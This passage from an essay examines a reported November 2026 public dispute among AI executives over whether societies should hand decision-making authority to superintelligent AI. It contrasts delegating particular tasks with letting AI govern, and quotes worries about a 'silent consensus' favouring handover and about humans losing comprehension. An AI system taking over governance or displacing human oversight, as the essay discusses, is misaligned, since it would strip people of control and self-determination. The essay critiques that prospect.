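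One busy person who copies her assistant's voting recommendation does no harm and, as a defender could reply, no one proposes to abolish elections. But if millions copied the same assistant, its maker would have more influence over the result than any newspaper has had.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whole societies delegating decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than people), and in many cases should. Her sources were anonymous, but she also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also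 said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

Anthropic's rivals had already argued against a handover, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

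An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei denied believing that people should surrender free will to AI, writing that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He added that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that they repeat slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by the report, which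 "speaks for itself".

Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but sees a case for letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A passenger in a self-driving car still decides where to go, whereas a government decides what people may do, and they can't easily leave. This distinction is more useful than the phrase "free will", which obscured the disagreement because nobody had proposed to remove anyone's ability to choose.

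One of his earlier examples is hard to place on the harmless side of that line. In a 2024 essay, he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". He offered this as one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values, but the AI systems would still be deciding who gets what, which is a large part of governing.

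OpenAI then set out its own position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI and Anthropic both sell systems that take over more and more work, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before the dispute, so each had a commercial interest in seeming the safer choice.

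Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus" and rejects it. In the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share it because they feel "that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. The writer Ruxandra Teslo met one such person, an employee of a large AI company. In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, he says of rule by a benevolent AI, "It's not my preferred outcome", but adds that he can see no alternative. Expecting a handover is not a reason to hand over power, just as the traveller's 90 per cent is not a reason to miss the wedding. But if enough people in the industry treat a handover as settled, they may help to bring it about.

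In remarks that Castro quotes, Harari worries that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because finance, politics and science will have become too complicated for them to follow. Even if people never handed over power, they could then understand too little to use their votes and vetoes well.
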